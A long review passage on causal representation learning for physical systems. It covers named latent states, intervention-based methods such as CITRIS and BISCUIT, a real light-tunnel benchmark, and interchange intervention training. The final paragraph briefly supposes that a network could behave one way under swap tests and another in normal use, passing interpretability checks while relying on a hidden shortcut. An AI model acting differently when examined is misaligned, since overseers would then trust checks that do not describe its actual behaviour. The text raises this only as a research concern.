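A separate encoder helped when the latent state was quantised and hurt when it was continuous. The simplest design, with one continuous encoder, performed best in all three tasks, even with rougher labels. The case for a separate encoder is therefore weaker than the first set of results suggested. But this test measures how much useful detail survives in the pictures, not how accurately the model estimates the state, so a separate encoder may still be worth having for an operator who wants the state.

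### Checking a plan before acting

A named state lets an operator compare a plan with a limit stated in ordinary units. Suppose that the pole must never lean more than 12 degrees. Given a list of planned pushes, the model calculates the angle after each one, and a few lines of ordinary software reject the plan unless

$$|\hat\theta_{t+k}| + \varepsilon_k < 12^\circ \quad\text{for every step } k,$$

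where $\varepsilon_k$ allows for the forecast's error at that step. To change the limit to 8 degrees, the operator changes one number. Safety filters can also work on an unnamed latent state by learning which states lead to failure, but a new limit may then require new training.

Mao and Ruchkin demonstrated the forecast that such a check needs, but did not run the check itself. They write that named states could enable formal verification and run-time shielding, in which software blocks an unsafe action before the machine carries it out. Peper and colleagues also list verification as a future use of their approach.

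The published errors aren't enough to set $\varepsilon_k$. Each is an average over many forecasts that combines positions, angles and speeds, while the check depends on how large the error in the angle alone could be in a bad case. The forecasts also cover only 0.6 seconds (thirty steps of CartPole), which may be enough to block a single bad push but not to approve a long manoeuvre.

A check can also use only the variables that the designer included. The state in the Donkey Car equations consists of the car's position, heading and speed. With a map, software could use that state to calculate the distance to a fixed wall, but not to a pedestrian, because the state has no variable for pedestrians.

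### When the equations are wrong

The designer must also choose the form of the equations. Mao and Ruchkin consider this realistic because engineers already have well-established models of many vehicles, robot arms and aircraft, and they leave the discovery of unknown dynamics to future work. Their argument is good for a car on a dry road, but it doesn't cover the soft materials and contacts that make up much of a household robot's work.

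When a familiar physical model leaves out an effect, a named constant can absorb the error. The bicycle equations assume that the tyres don't slip, and Mao and Ruchkin acknowledge that they leave out friction and slip. Suppose that slipping tyres make the car turn 10 per cent less than its steering implies. The model can match this by learning a length of $3.68/0.9 = 4.09$. Its forecasts would be good on similar bends, but the number labelled "length" would partly reflect slip. The paper's lander equations also leave out gravity, but this is probably an error in the write-up. A model trained without gravity would tend to underestimate the engine's thrust, because it would fit only the thrust left after supporting the lander's weight, yet their model's estimate was within 1 per cent of the true value.

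The recovered state can also become less accurate, since the dynamics term helps to train the physical encoder. If the middle of the range for the pole's angle is 10 degrees, but the wrong equations would predict the next picture correctly only from an angle of 12, the loss is lowest somewhere in between. Wider ranges don't weaken the pull towards 10 degrees, because the penalty depends on the midpoint.

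An engineer could look for this kind of error by driving the car around the same bend at several speeds and fitting its length separately at each speed. A car's length doesn't depend on its speed, so if the fitted value grows as the car goes faster, the equations are missing something.

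## Learning the variables of a system from interventions on it

Mao and Ruchkin's model needed a rough label for each physical quantity in every picture, but designers often have no labels. A kitchen camera may show whether the stove is on and where the plate is, but nobody has labeled each frame with this information. Researchers in causal representation learning try to find such variables from the pictures themselves, usually with some record of what someone did to the system. They have proved that interventions on a physical system can reveal variables that passive data cannot. Their methods work well in simulators but have done badly on a simple piece of real laboratory equipment.

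### Two lamps and a rotation

Suppose that a camera watches a red lamp and a blue lamp. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their brightnesses, measured as distances from the average. They vary independently, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. One network stores $z_1$ and $z_2$ as its latent state. A second network stores the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

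The probability of a pair of brightnesses depends only on $z_1^2+z_2^2$, which equals $u^2+v^2$. So $u$ and $v$ are also independent Gaussians with a variance of 1. The second network's decoder can undo the rotation and draw exactly the same pictures as the first, so no number of further pictures would be evidence for one network over the other. But an operator who raises $u$ by 1 brightens both lamps by 0.71.

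The two brightnesses are therefore not identifiable from passive data. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give a general definition. Let $P_D(W)$ be the distribution of data that a world model $W$ predicts when researchers collect data in a certain way, $D$. The models are identifiable if, for any two of them,

$$P_D(W_1) = P_D(W_2) \;\Rightarrow\; W_1 \sim W_2,$$

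where $\sim$ means that the models differ only in harmless ways. Listing the blue lamp first is harmless, and so is measuring brightness in different units. Mixing the two lamps is not.

The same problem arises when the factors are not Gaussian. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new variables that each depend on every original factor but have the same joint distribution. One way is to stretch each factor until it follows a Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the stretching.

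The theorem applies when nothing else is known about the data or the model. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right variables anyway. Champion and colleagues made such an assumption when they looked for coordinates with a short equation of motion. But general-purpose assumptions have not worked reliably. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without the true labels.

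### When someone records which variable changed

Now suppose someone occasionally resets the red lamp to a random brightness. This changes $z_1$ but not $z_2$, whereas it changes both $u$ and $v$. If a designer builds into the network the assumption that each intervention acts on one variable, the rotated version no longer fits the data.

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, turned this into a training method. The data are sequences of pictures with a list of flags for each step. Flag $I_i$ is 1 if someone intervened on variable $i$ at that step and 0 otherwise. The flags don't include the variable's new value. Training then works as follows:

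1. An encoder turns each picture into a list of latent numbers.
2. The network learns to assign each number to one of the variables or to a leftover group.
3. A transition model predicts the next value of each group from the whole previous latent state and the flag for that group's variable. The leftover group gets no flag.
4. The loss rewards accurate predictions and accurately redrawn pictures.

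If $z_{(i)}$ is the group for variable $i$, with $i=0$ for the leftover group, the third step has the form

$$p(z^{t+1}\mid z^t, I^{t+1}) = \prod_{i=0}^{K} p\big(z_{(i)}^{t+1}\mid z^t, I_i^{t+1}\big).$$

With the lamps, a network that stores $z_1$ and $z_2$ can use the red flag to account for a jump in $z_1$. If a network instead stores $u$ and $v$ as separate groups, both numbers jump when someone resets the red lamp. Only one group has access to the red flag, so the network predicts the other group's number badly and has a higher loss.

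The guarantee assumes that the variables can be worked out from the picture, that their rules of change stay the same over time, and that they affect each other only from one step to the next. It also assumes that no flag is completely determined by another. Lippe and colleagues show that if someone always resets both lamps together, or never resets either, then in some systems no method can use these data to separate the two variables.

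Even when the assumptions hold, the method recovers only the part of a variable that the intervention affects. In the paper's example, a ball moves around inside one of two boxes, and interventions move it to the other box but keep its position relative to the walls. The method can find a variable that represents which box the ball is in, but it puts the ball's position inside the box in the leftover group.

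The tests of CITRIS used computer-drawn scenes of a teapot whose position, rotation, colour and lighting changed over time. Each variable had a 10 per cent chance of an intervention at each step. The better of two versions predicted each variable from its own group with an average R² of 0.98, and from the wrong groups with an R² of 0.01. The best earlier method scored 0.78 and 0.21. Results on a version of the video game Pong were similar.

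They also changed the latent state directly, by combining some groups from one picture with the rest from another. The decoder drew the combination, and a separate network measured the variables in the drawing. The average error was 0.04, on a scale where a random picture would score 1, and the measuring network's own error was 0.02. The variables in the drawn picture could therefore be controlled through the latent state, which has been shown for few of the models described so far.

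CITRIS also showed signs of fragility. Its simpler version relied on an extra network trained to guess the flags from the latent groups. The theorem doesn't require this network, but without it the R² fell from 0.96 to 0.79. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the method also fails to recover the right causal relations when variables affect each other within a single time step. This could easily happen when a camera with a low frame rate films a collision. A successor to CITRIS allows such effects, but only if each intervention completely overrides the usual causes of the variable it targets.

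### When only the action is known

A robot's log usually records its motor commands but not which objects they moved. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the flags that mark which variables were changed and keeps only the action, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the place where a user clicked on a picture. The network has to work out which variables each action affects.

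To make this possible, they assume that each variable has just two ways of changing, one when the action affects it and one when it doesn't. The lamps again show why this helps. Suppose that an action raises a lamp's average brightness from 0 to 1 if it affects that lamp. The averages are then:

| Lamps affected | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
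| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Each true brightness has two possible averages, while $u$ and $v$ have three each, so a network that gives every latent number a single on/off switch can represent the two true brightnesses but not $u$ and $v$.

With more variables, the proof needs a further condition. For Gaussian noise, this condition holds if an action changes both the average and the spread of a variable. It also holds if the size of the shift depends on the previous state in a different way for each variable, as it usually would for several moving objects that a robot might hit. The network is then guaranteed to find each variable up to relabelling and a reversible change of scale. Someone still has to find out which latent number represents the stove and what its values mean, but Lippe and colleagues suggest that a few labelled examples would be enough to match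 names to variables.

The number of different actions can be surprisingly small. With $n$ actions, each variable has a string of $n$ yes-or-no answers to whether each action affects it. No two variables may have the same string or exactly opposite strings, and a string of all yeses or all noes is useless. This leaves $2^{n-1}-1$ usable strings, so $K$ variables need at least

$$n = \lfloor \log_2 K \rfloor + 2$$

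actions, where the brackets mean rounding down. Eighteen variables need only six. The count can be higher if an action's effect depends on the state, since a gripper can't move a plate that it can't reach.

Lippe and colleagues compared BISCUIT with three earlier methods in two simulators. One simulator, iTHOR, modeled a kitchen with 18 variables, including whether the microwave was on and where an egg and a plate were. BISCUIT's R² there was 0.96 for the matching latent numbers and 0.15 for the others, compared with 0.63 and 0.45 for the best earlier method. BISCUIT didn't fully separate the egg from the plate. The researchers think this is because the two could never occupy the same place and the agent could pick up only one at a time.

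In one demonstration, researchers replaced the latent values for a stove and a microwave with those from another picture. The decoder drew a lit stove beside a raw egg, although in the simulator the egg cooks as soon as the stove turns on. This is good evidence that the model stores the stove and the egg separately. The demonstration doesn't test whether the model would then predict a cooked egg.

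The other simulator was CausalWorld, in which a robot with three fingers touches a cube. BISCUIT scored 0.97 and 0.01, while the earlier methods scored about 0.3 for the matching numbers because they failed to redraw the robot and the cube. The cube's position, rotation and speed counted as a single variable, because the same touches affected all three. The recovered variables also include the friction of the floor, stage and cube. Friction is the kind of hidden property that a robot needs to know, but the researchers had displayed each value as a colour, so the model only had to read it from the picture. Tan and colleagues set a harder problem by making objects look identical, so that only their motion revealed their mass.

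### A test with real light

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests methods of this kind on real equipment. The rig is a closed tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue light ($R$, $G$ and $B$) and the angles of the two filters ($\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$). Sensors also measure the filter angles, the electrical current and the light at three points.

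The physics is simple. The colours affect the pixels almost linearly until the camera is overexposed, and the share of the light that gets through both filters varies with their angles as

$$\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2) + \beta_0,$$

with the small constant $\beta_0$ allowing for light that leaks through when the filters are at right angles. This share depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filter frames also reveal each angle separately. When Gamella and colleagues trained an ordinary network with the true inputs as labels, it recovered all five reliably from new pictures. So the information was there.

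They chose three methods to represent different approaches, partly because code was available for them:

- Contrastive causal representation learning compares passive data with data from an intervention on each input. It received 10,000 pictures from each of six conditions.
- A multiview method looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. For example, a picture and a reading from the first angle sensor share only $\theta_1$.
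- CITRIS received a sequence of pictures with flags for the interventions.

They then repeated the tests with a simulator that produced pictures from the same inputs without random noise. These are the average scores over five runs for the two methods that use interventions:

| Method | Measure | Real rig | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Correlation with the true inputs (ideally 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
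| Contrastive | Errors in the causal links between inputs (ideally 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | R² from the correct latent group (ideally 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² from a wrong group (ideally 0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The multiview method recovered the colours when it compared the pictures with the current and the first two light sensors. It failed to recover either filter angle, although the angle sensors measure the angles almost directly. The part of the network that processed the sensor readings had learned the angles, but the part that processed the pictures had not. The method did about as badly with the simulator.

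The contrastive method's failure is the easiest to explain. Its theory and code assume that the same inputs always give the same picture, but the tunnel's light flickers 2,000 times a second and its camera adds noise that varies with the filter angles. The method worked much better on simulated pictures without noise, so Gamella and colleagues conclude that it is very sensitive to noise. This is probably right, but a small network generated the simulated pictures and may also have smoothed out other details of the real ones.

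The researchers couldn't explain the other two failures. Both methods did badly even on the simulated data, so noise can't be the main reason. The researchers searched many training settings, reproduced the methods' original experiments, and got help from the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods, but they couldn't rule out an unsuitable network design or too little data. The proofs assume unlimited data and training that finds the best possible solution, so a method can fail in practice even if its theorem is correct.

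A computer program generated the relations between the five inputs, so the rig tests whether a method can recover the inputs from real pictures, but not whether the method's assumptions about causes hold in nature. Gamella and colleagues left out a step that the developers of CITRIS had used to choose between trained models, because it needs the true values and an extra dataset that is costly to collect on a physical system. Leaving it out may have lowered the score, but a user without the true values would have had to do the same.

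### After the failure

A correction added to the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues clarifies that different inputs do produce different pictures and fixes a mistaken statement about the R² scores for the multiview method. It doesn't change the overall finding.

Two later papers address easier tasks on the same kind of rig. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) describes a program that received 40,000 sets of measurements from four conditions. The program was told which condition was passive, but not which colour the researchers had intervened on in each of the other three. It recovered the direction of all 23 causal links, two programmed between the colours and 21 physical ones from the colours to the sensors. But its inputs were the brightness settings and sensor readings themselves, so it didn't have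 to discover any variables. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the benchmark's data to predict a light sensor's reading from the red setting while the filter angles are hidden. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a method that recovers all five inputs from the tunnel's pictures without using the inputs' values as labels.

To use CITRIS, an engineer has to know which variable each intervention changed. On most machines, the computer that made the change also has a record of the new value, so the engineer can train an ordinary network on that value directly. This worked on the rig when CITRIS did not. Learning from interventions seems most useful for things that a machine affects but doesn't measure, such as whether a drawer is open or an egg is cooked. Flags marking interventions on these are harder to get, so BISCUIT's approach is more relevant, but it wasn't among the methods tested on the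 rig.

### Hiding an object instead of moving it

Some researchers try to get part of the benefit of interventions from passive video. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) start with an encoder that divides each frame into a few "slots", ideally one per object. During training, they hide the slots of one or more randomly chosen objects in every past frame except the first. They train a predictor to fill in the hidden slots and predict future ones from the objects that remain visible and any recorded actions. The first frame is used to identify which objects are hidden.

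A predictor that sees every object's past can do well by continuing each object's own motion and ignoring collisions. Hiding an object's past forces the predictor to use the other objects to work out where that object went. Nam and colleagues prove that a predictor which ignores relevant information in the visible objects can't reach the lowest possible loss on the hidden ones.

Hiding four objects at a time raised accuracy from 48 to 69 per cent on questions about what would have happened in simulated videos if an object had been absent or different. The number of hidden objects needs tuning. With another encoder, hiding two raised accuracy from 41 to 60 per cent, but hiding four lowered it to 34. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, hiding one object raised the success rate from 76 to 89 per cent. A model that used about a hundred times as many latent numbers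 reached 91 per cent but took more than eight times as long to plan.

Nam and colleagues call the hiding a "latent intervention", but it changes only the predictor's input, not the object's motion in the video. If two boats rock on the same waves, a predictor could fill in one boat's motion from the other's, even though pushing one would not affect the other. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that "causal" in their title is not a claim of identifiability. Within a slot, the training also does not separate an object's mass from its position, so an operator who wanted to set the mass would not know which number to change.

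### Using a model only when it passes a test

A learned model may be wrong even if its variables have the right names. *CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) studies a controller that is supposed to use its model only when the model is reliable. The model predicts how each variable in a simulated machine depends on the others and on the action. It is given the true variables during training, so the experiment is about using named variables rather than discovering them.

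The reliability test is easy to state. Let $\bar e$ be the model's recent squared error in predicting the next step, divided by how much the variables normally vary, and let $n$ be the number of available actions. The weight given to the model's advice is

$$\rho = \frac{0.70 - \tfrac{n}{2}\,\bar e}{0.35},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With two actions, the advice gets full weight if $\bar e$ is at most 0.35 and none if it is 0.70 or more. Two other rules limit the advice further. It counts for less when the main controller strongly prefers one action, and it counts for nothing unless the model recommends the action that the main controller already prefers.

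In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the model passed the test in seven of ten training runs, but Zhang and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. Under their rules, the model's advice could only support the action the machine already preferred. The machine always took that action in the evaluation, so the advice never changed what it did. The system ranked first overall among ten, but they credit the main controller for this. They also report that the accuracy of the model's causal links had no relation to how much each run improved (a correlation of −0.15), but this finding matters little because the model could not affect the outcome.

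In a second task, swinging up a pendulum, they report that the test rejected the model in all ten runs. But no model was trained for this task, because a fixed rule in the controller switched the model off whenever a task had more than two actions, and the pendulum had five. The rejections result from that rule, so they are little evidence of whether the test can detect a bad model. The rule was there because, in earlier trials, a controller that relied heavily on the model's plans did slightly worse. Falling back on a trusted controller is sensible, but this experiment doesn't establish that a reliability test can determine when to do so.

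### Moving a real machine

Interventions give a reason to prefer one set of variables over a mixture of them that fits passive data equally well, but only when combined with assumptions about what each intervention affects. An engineer has to make sure those assumptions hold on the actual machine.

Recording a robot's actions may not be enough to learn what those actions cause. Kori and Russo give the conditions under which a model's prediction for an action counts as a prediction of what the action would cause. Either someone must choose the actions at random, or the model's state must include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Each action must also have some chance of being taken in every relevant state. The thermostat in the earlier example broke this last condition because it used only one heater setting at any given outdoor temperature. Kori and Russo add that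 the parts of a world model must agree with each other. A network can safely swap its labels for a red and a blue block only if the command to push the red block then acts on the slot that now holds that block. Their paper is a theoretical synthesis and contains no experiments.

Collecting interventions takes a long time mostly because they must be repeated. BISCUIT's formula counts different kinds of action, but a network needs many examples of each kind. The contrastive method used 60,000 pictures of a tunnel with five inputs. If a robot arm needed ten seconds to push an object and put it back, the same number of trials would take almost a week without a break. One way to reduce this time is to train the encoder and decoder on passive video, which is easier to collect, and use interventions only to separate the variables afterwards. Lippe and colleagues tried a version of this with CITRIS.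 They left two of seven object shapes out of the intervention data, and the R² on those shapes was still 0.94, although leakage between variables rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

Some variables are hard to intervene on, even with more time. The full light tunnel was designed for interventions, yet according to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), researchers can intervene on only 32 of its 41 measured variables. A robot in a kitchen can open the fridge but can't set the friction of the floor. It can try another floor, but that may also change the colour and the slope. If two properties always change together, the data won't be enough to distinguish them.

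Safety conflicts with the need to try every action. A car that never brakes hard on ice gives its model no data about what hard braking on ice does. Software that blocks dangerous actions creates the same gap. If a human driver takes over whenever they see a child that the camera can't, the recorded action again depends on something missing from the model.

Small random changes around normal operation are often a reasonable compromise. In the heated room, an extra kilowatt for 15 minutes raises the temperature by half a degree, which nobody would mind, and repeating this at random times would reveal the heater's effect. Small changes to a car's steering on a dry road would also be fairly safe, but they would not show what happens when the tyres slide.

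## Training a network to match a causal model under swapped activations

Experiments on a real machine can show how its variables affect each other, but not which numbers inside a network stand for them. Liao and Cao looked for such numbers by swapping activations between two runs of a trained network. Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of swap during training. The designer writes a causal model of the task and assigns each variable in the model to particular numbers in the network. Training then penalises the network whenever its output after a swap differs from what the causal model predicts.

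*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and tested it on images and language. As *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out, the researcher has to supply the causal model. The method should therefore suit physical systems, because their causal models are already in textbooks, but hardly anyone has tried it on them.

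### A car's stopping distance

A braking car stops after a distance of roughly

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between the tyres and the road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, here rounded to 10 m/s². Suppose that a network predicts this distance from a car's cameras and sensors. (This is an illustration, not a reported experiment.) The designer reserves ten numbers in a middle layer for speed and another ten for friction. One step of training then works as follows:

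1. Pick two inputs. In the "base" input, the car travels at 10 m/s on a road with $\mu = 0.5$, so it stops in 10 metres. In the "source" input, it travels at 20 m/s with $\mu = 0.8$ and stops in 25 metres.
2. Run the network on the source and save its ten speed numbers.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite its speed numbers with the saved ones before computing the later layers.
4. Make the same change in the causal model. With the source's speed and the base's friction, the distance is $20^2/(2 \times 0.5 \times 10) = 40$ metres.
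5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's answer closer to 40.

Over many pairs of inputs $b$ and $s$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{b,s} \ell\big(N_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\; C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

Here $N_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output for base input $b$ when the activations for variable $V$ come from source input $s$. The causal model's output after the same swap is $C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$, and $\ell$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Designers can add this loss to the ordinary task loss. Gradients flow back through both runs, so the layers before the swap learn from both inputs.

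The target of 40 metres rules out some networks that get every ordinary answer right. If a network stored the stopping distance in its speed numbers, it would answer 25 after the swap. It would also answer 25 if it stored both speed and friction there and used both, even though a probe could read the speed perfectly from those numbers.

However, the loss doesn't require the network to store speed in metres per second. The ten numbers could encode the square of the speed or some more complicated function of it. An operator could find out what would happen at 20 m/s by copying the numbers from a recording made at that speed, but couldn't type in "20".

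### Scoring a partial match

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. For a set $P$ of pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{V\leftarrow s}(b) = C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the measure with a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. It has one hidden number for each statement and answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. The network is right for all four possible inputs but fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps. When only statement A is true, A's number is 0.45, and when only statement B is true, B's number is 0.5. A swap that combines these two numbers should produce "true", but they add up to only 0.95. One training update on a failed swap raised accuracy on the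 swaps from 81.25 to 100 per cent without changing the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues define the strict form of this relation in *Causal Abstraction*. Each variable in the causal model has its own non-overlapping group of neurons, and some neurons may belong to no group. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention in the causal model. Peper and colleagues' definition of a physically interpretable model has a similar requirement, with a step forward in time in place of the intervention.

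In practice, designers test a sample of pairs, and the loss doesn't reach zero. *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy supports the match on the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

Exact matching is also too strict for stopping distances, because it would count an answer of 39.9 metres instead of 40 as a failure. The theory allows for approximate abstraction, where the designer chooses how to measure the gap between outputs, which interventions to test and how to combine the results. For a braking car, the largest error would probably matter more than the average, since the average could be half a metre even if one error was 20 metres.

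### Digits, grids and sentences

None of the three original experiments involved controlling a physical system. In one, the input was a picture of four handwritten digits, one in each corner. The top-left digit determined which of the other three the network had to report. The causal model had one variable for each digit, each assigned to the matching quarter of an early layer. The training pictures left out certain digits in certain corners, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, to test whether the network could handle them there.

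| Training | Correct answers, test pictures | Swap accuracy, test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus reading out each digit | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, plus spliced pictures | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swaps, plus reading out each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Swaps within the same corner only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Most of the improvement came from moving digits between corners. Copying the activity for a 3 from the bottom left to the top right trains the later layers on a combination that the training pictures lack. When Geiger and colleagues allowed swaps only within the same corner, the network failed almost completely. Cutting and pasting the pictures themselves worked nearly as well (90.9 per cent correct) as swapping activity (93.9 per cent). Training the network to make each digit readable did not help by itself, much as a similar readout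 of mass did not improve Tan and colleagues' forecasts.

The experiment closest to robotics used a simulated agent on a grid. The network received a written command to reach an object of a certain size, colour and shape, and had to produce the right sequence of moves. The designers assigned 25 numbers to each of those three properties and 50 each to the horizontal and vertical distances to the object. These are the percentages of move sequences that were entirely correct on four kinds of new problem:

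| New element | Ordinary | Readouts | Swaps | Swaps and readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour combination | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 |
| Size combination | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
| Direction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Length of route | 5.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 25.8 |

Swaps and readouts worked best together. But even the best network usually failed when it had to move in a new direction or over a new distance, and its swap accuracy on those problems was only 12 and 8 per cent. These results are the most relevant to a machine that has to move.

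The third task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. The network was BERT, an early language model, and the causal model had a single variable for how two matching phrases were related. Swap training brought both ordinary accuracy and swap accuracy close to 100 per cent. Adding recombined sentences to the training data also brought ordinary accuracy close to 100 per cent, but swap accuracy was very low. This is the clearest evidence that the swap-training loss has an effect that better data can't reproduce. In the digit task, better data alone produced high swap accuracy, probably because that kind of image network already processes each region of a picture separately.

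### Blood sugar and robot arms

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used the method on a system that changes over time. Their causal model was a simulator of how people with type 1 diabetes process sugar and insulin, with 13 variables such as the amount of insulin in the liver. They built a network from 13 modules, one for each variable, and connected the modules in the same way that the simulator's equations connect the variables. The network predicted blood sugar at four times between 30 minutes and two hours after breakfast. They used 200 simulated patients to develop it and another 30 to test it.

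Training with swaps lowered the error at all four times. Mean squared error fell by 96 (mg/dL)² at one hour and 128 (mg/dL)² at two hours. But the results with and without swaps overlapped, and there were too few for a significance test. Earlier models from other researchers mostly had lower errors, although some of those researchers tested on fewer patients.

Splitting the loss by variable also showed that the network matched the simulator least well in the modules for glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin. Such a diagnosis could help an engineer even when the network's predictions are good.

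The method had serious difficulty with feedback. In the simulator, glucose moves from the blood into the tissues and back again. The network went directly to the prediction time without computing the steps in between, which turned these exchanges into loops that the method couldn't handle, so Esponera and Cinà deleted some of the terms. When they restored the terms, none of the four network designs they tried improved on every measure at every prediction time. Similar feedback is common in machines and occurs in any room with a thermostat. Giving each variable a separate copy for every time step would remove the loops, but Esponera and Cinà expect this to require much more data.

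Researchers have used swaps to test robot models after training. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports more than 775,000 swaps in three models that turn pictures and instructions into arm movements. The researchers compared the effects with a causal model that had separate variables for the object named in the instruction and the location of each object. They scored each swap by how far it moved the planned path towards the other object, from 0 for no effect to 1 for all the way. A designer could use a similar score for continuous outputs during training.

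As of late 2026, the blood sugar study seems to be the only published use of this training method on a dynamical system, and nobody seems to have used it to train a robot or a self-driving car. Other later work has little to do with physics. *CAuSE* (2025), for example, uses the loss to help explain classifiers that combine several kinds of input. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no state-of-the-art model yet had an architecture or loss designed around interpretability.

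### When any network matches any causal model

A researcher studying a finished network can't assign its variables in advance and has to look for them. This usually means searching for an invertible function $\varphi$ that converts a layer's activity into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable of interest. The researcher converts the activity from both runs, swaps the numbers that stand for the variable, and converts the result back. If $\varphi$ is a rotation, this swaps the activity along certain directions.

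Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test means very little if $\varphi$ can be any invertible function. Under fairly mild assumptions, any causal model that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it. Different inputs must produce different activity in every layer, every output must still be reachable from every layer, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to hold the variables. The possible inputs must also be countable, which they are for digital sensors.

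The stopping-distance example illustrates why. A complicated enough $\varphi$ could identify the two original inputs from the mixed activity, calculate the answer of 40 metres itself, and return activity that makes the network output "40". The network would pass the test even though $\varphi$ had done the calculation.

Their experiments suggest this can happen in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task in which two people appear in a sentence, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a complicated $\varphi$, swap accuracy reached 100 per cent on untrained models with random weights. With rotations, accuracy matched the model's ability at the task much more closely. The complicated mappings also failed on test sentences with names that were not in the data used to train $\varphi$.

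*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and argues that a good explanation must also predict what a network will do with new kinds of input. An arbitrary mapping is unlikely to do this. This reply is reasonable, but it means that high swap accuracy on familiar inputs isn't enough to show that an explanation is good.

Simple mappings can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Now take a direction halfway between the two,

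$$u = \frac{n + s}{\sqrt2},$$

where $n$ is the useless neuron and $s$ is the direction that controls the verb. Swapping along $u$ from a sentence about a man to one about a woman moves the activity along $s$ by 1, even if the two sentences had the same value of $s$ to begin with. If that is enough to change "is" to "are", the test suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb, when it does nothing of the kind. The researchers found similar false matches in real language models, on grammar and on two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

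### Fixing the mapping before training

Interchange intervention training avoids most of this problem, because the designer chooses the neurons before training and never searches for a mapping. In the car example, a swap copies ten particular numbers and does nothing else. If the network then answers 40 metres, the later layers must have calculated it from those ten numbers and the rest of the base run's activity. Copying a neuron with no outgoing connections would have no effect. (In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), researchers do the opposite, keeping the network fixed and using swaps to train the mapping.)

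The designer may still have to try several locations in the network for a variable. In the digit task, the method worked only when each quarter of the layer lay directly above its own digit, and it was ineffective near the network's output. With BERT, it worked best from the sixth layer onwards. Trying a handful of locations is far less likely to produce a false match than searching through all invertible functions.

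A more serious concern is that the network might behave differently during a swap. Ordinary inputs never produce the combination of 0.45 and 0.5 in the tiny true-or-false network, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that swaps often create activity outside a network's normal range. A large network could in principle learn two methods, predicting stopping distance by some shortcut in normal use and using the speed numbers only when they don't match the rest of its activity. It would then pass every swap test, even though the causal model would not describe how it normally works. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

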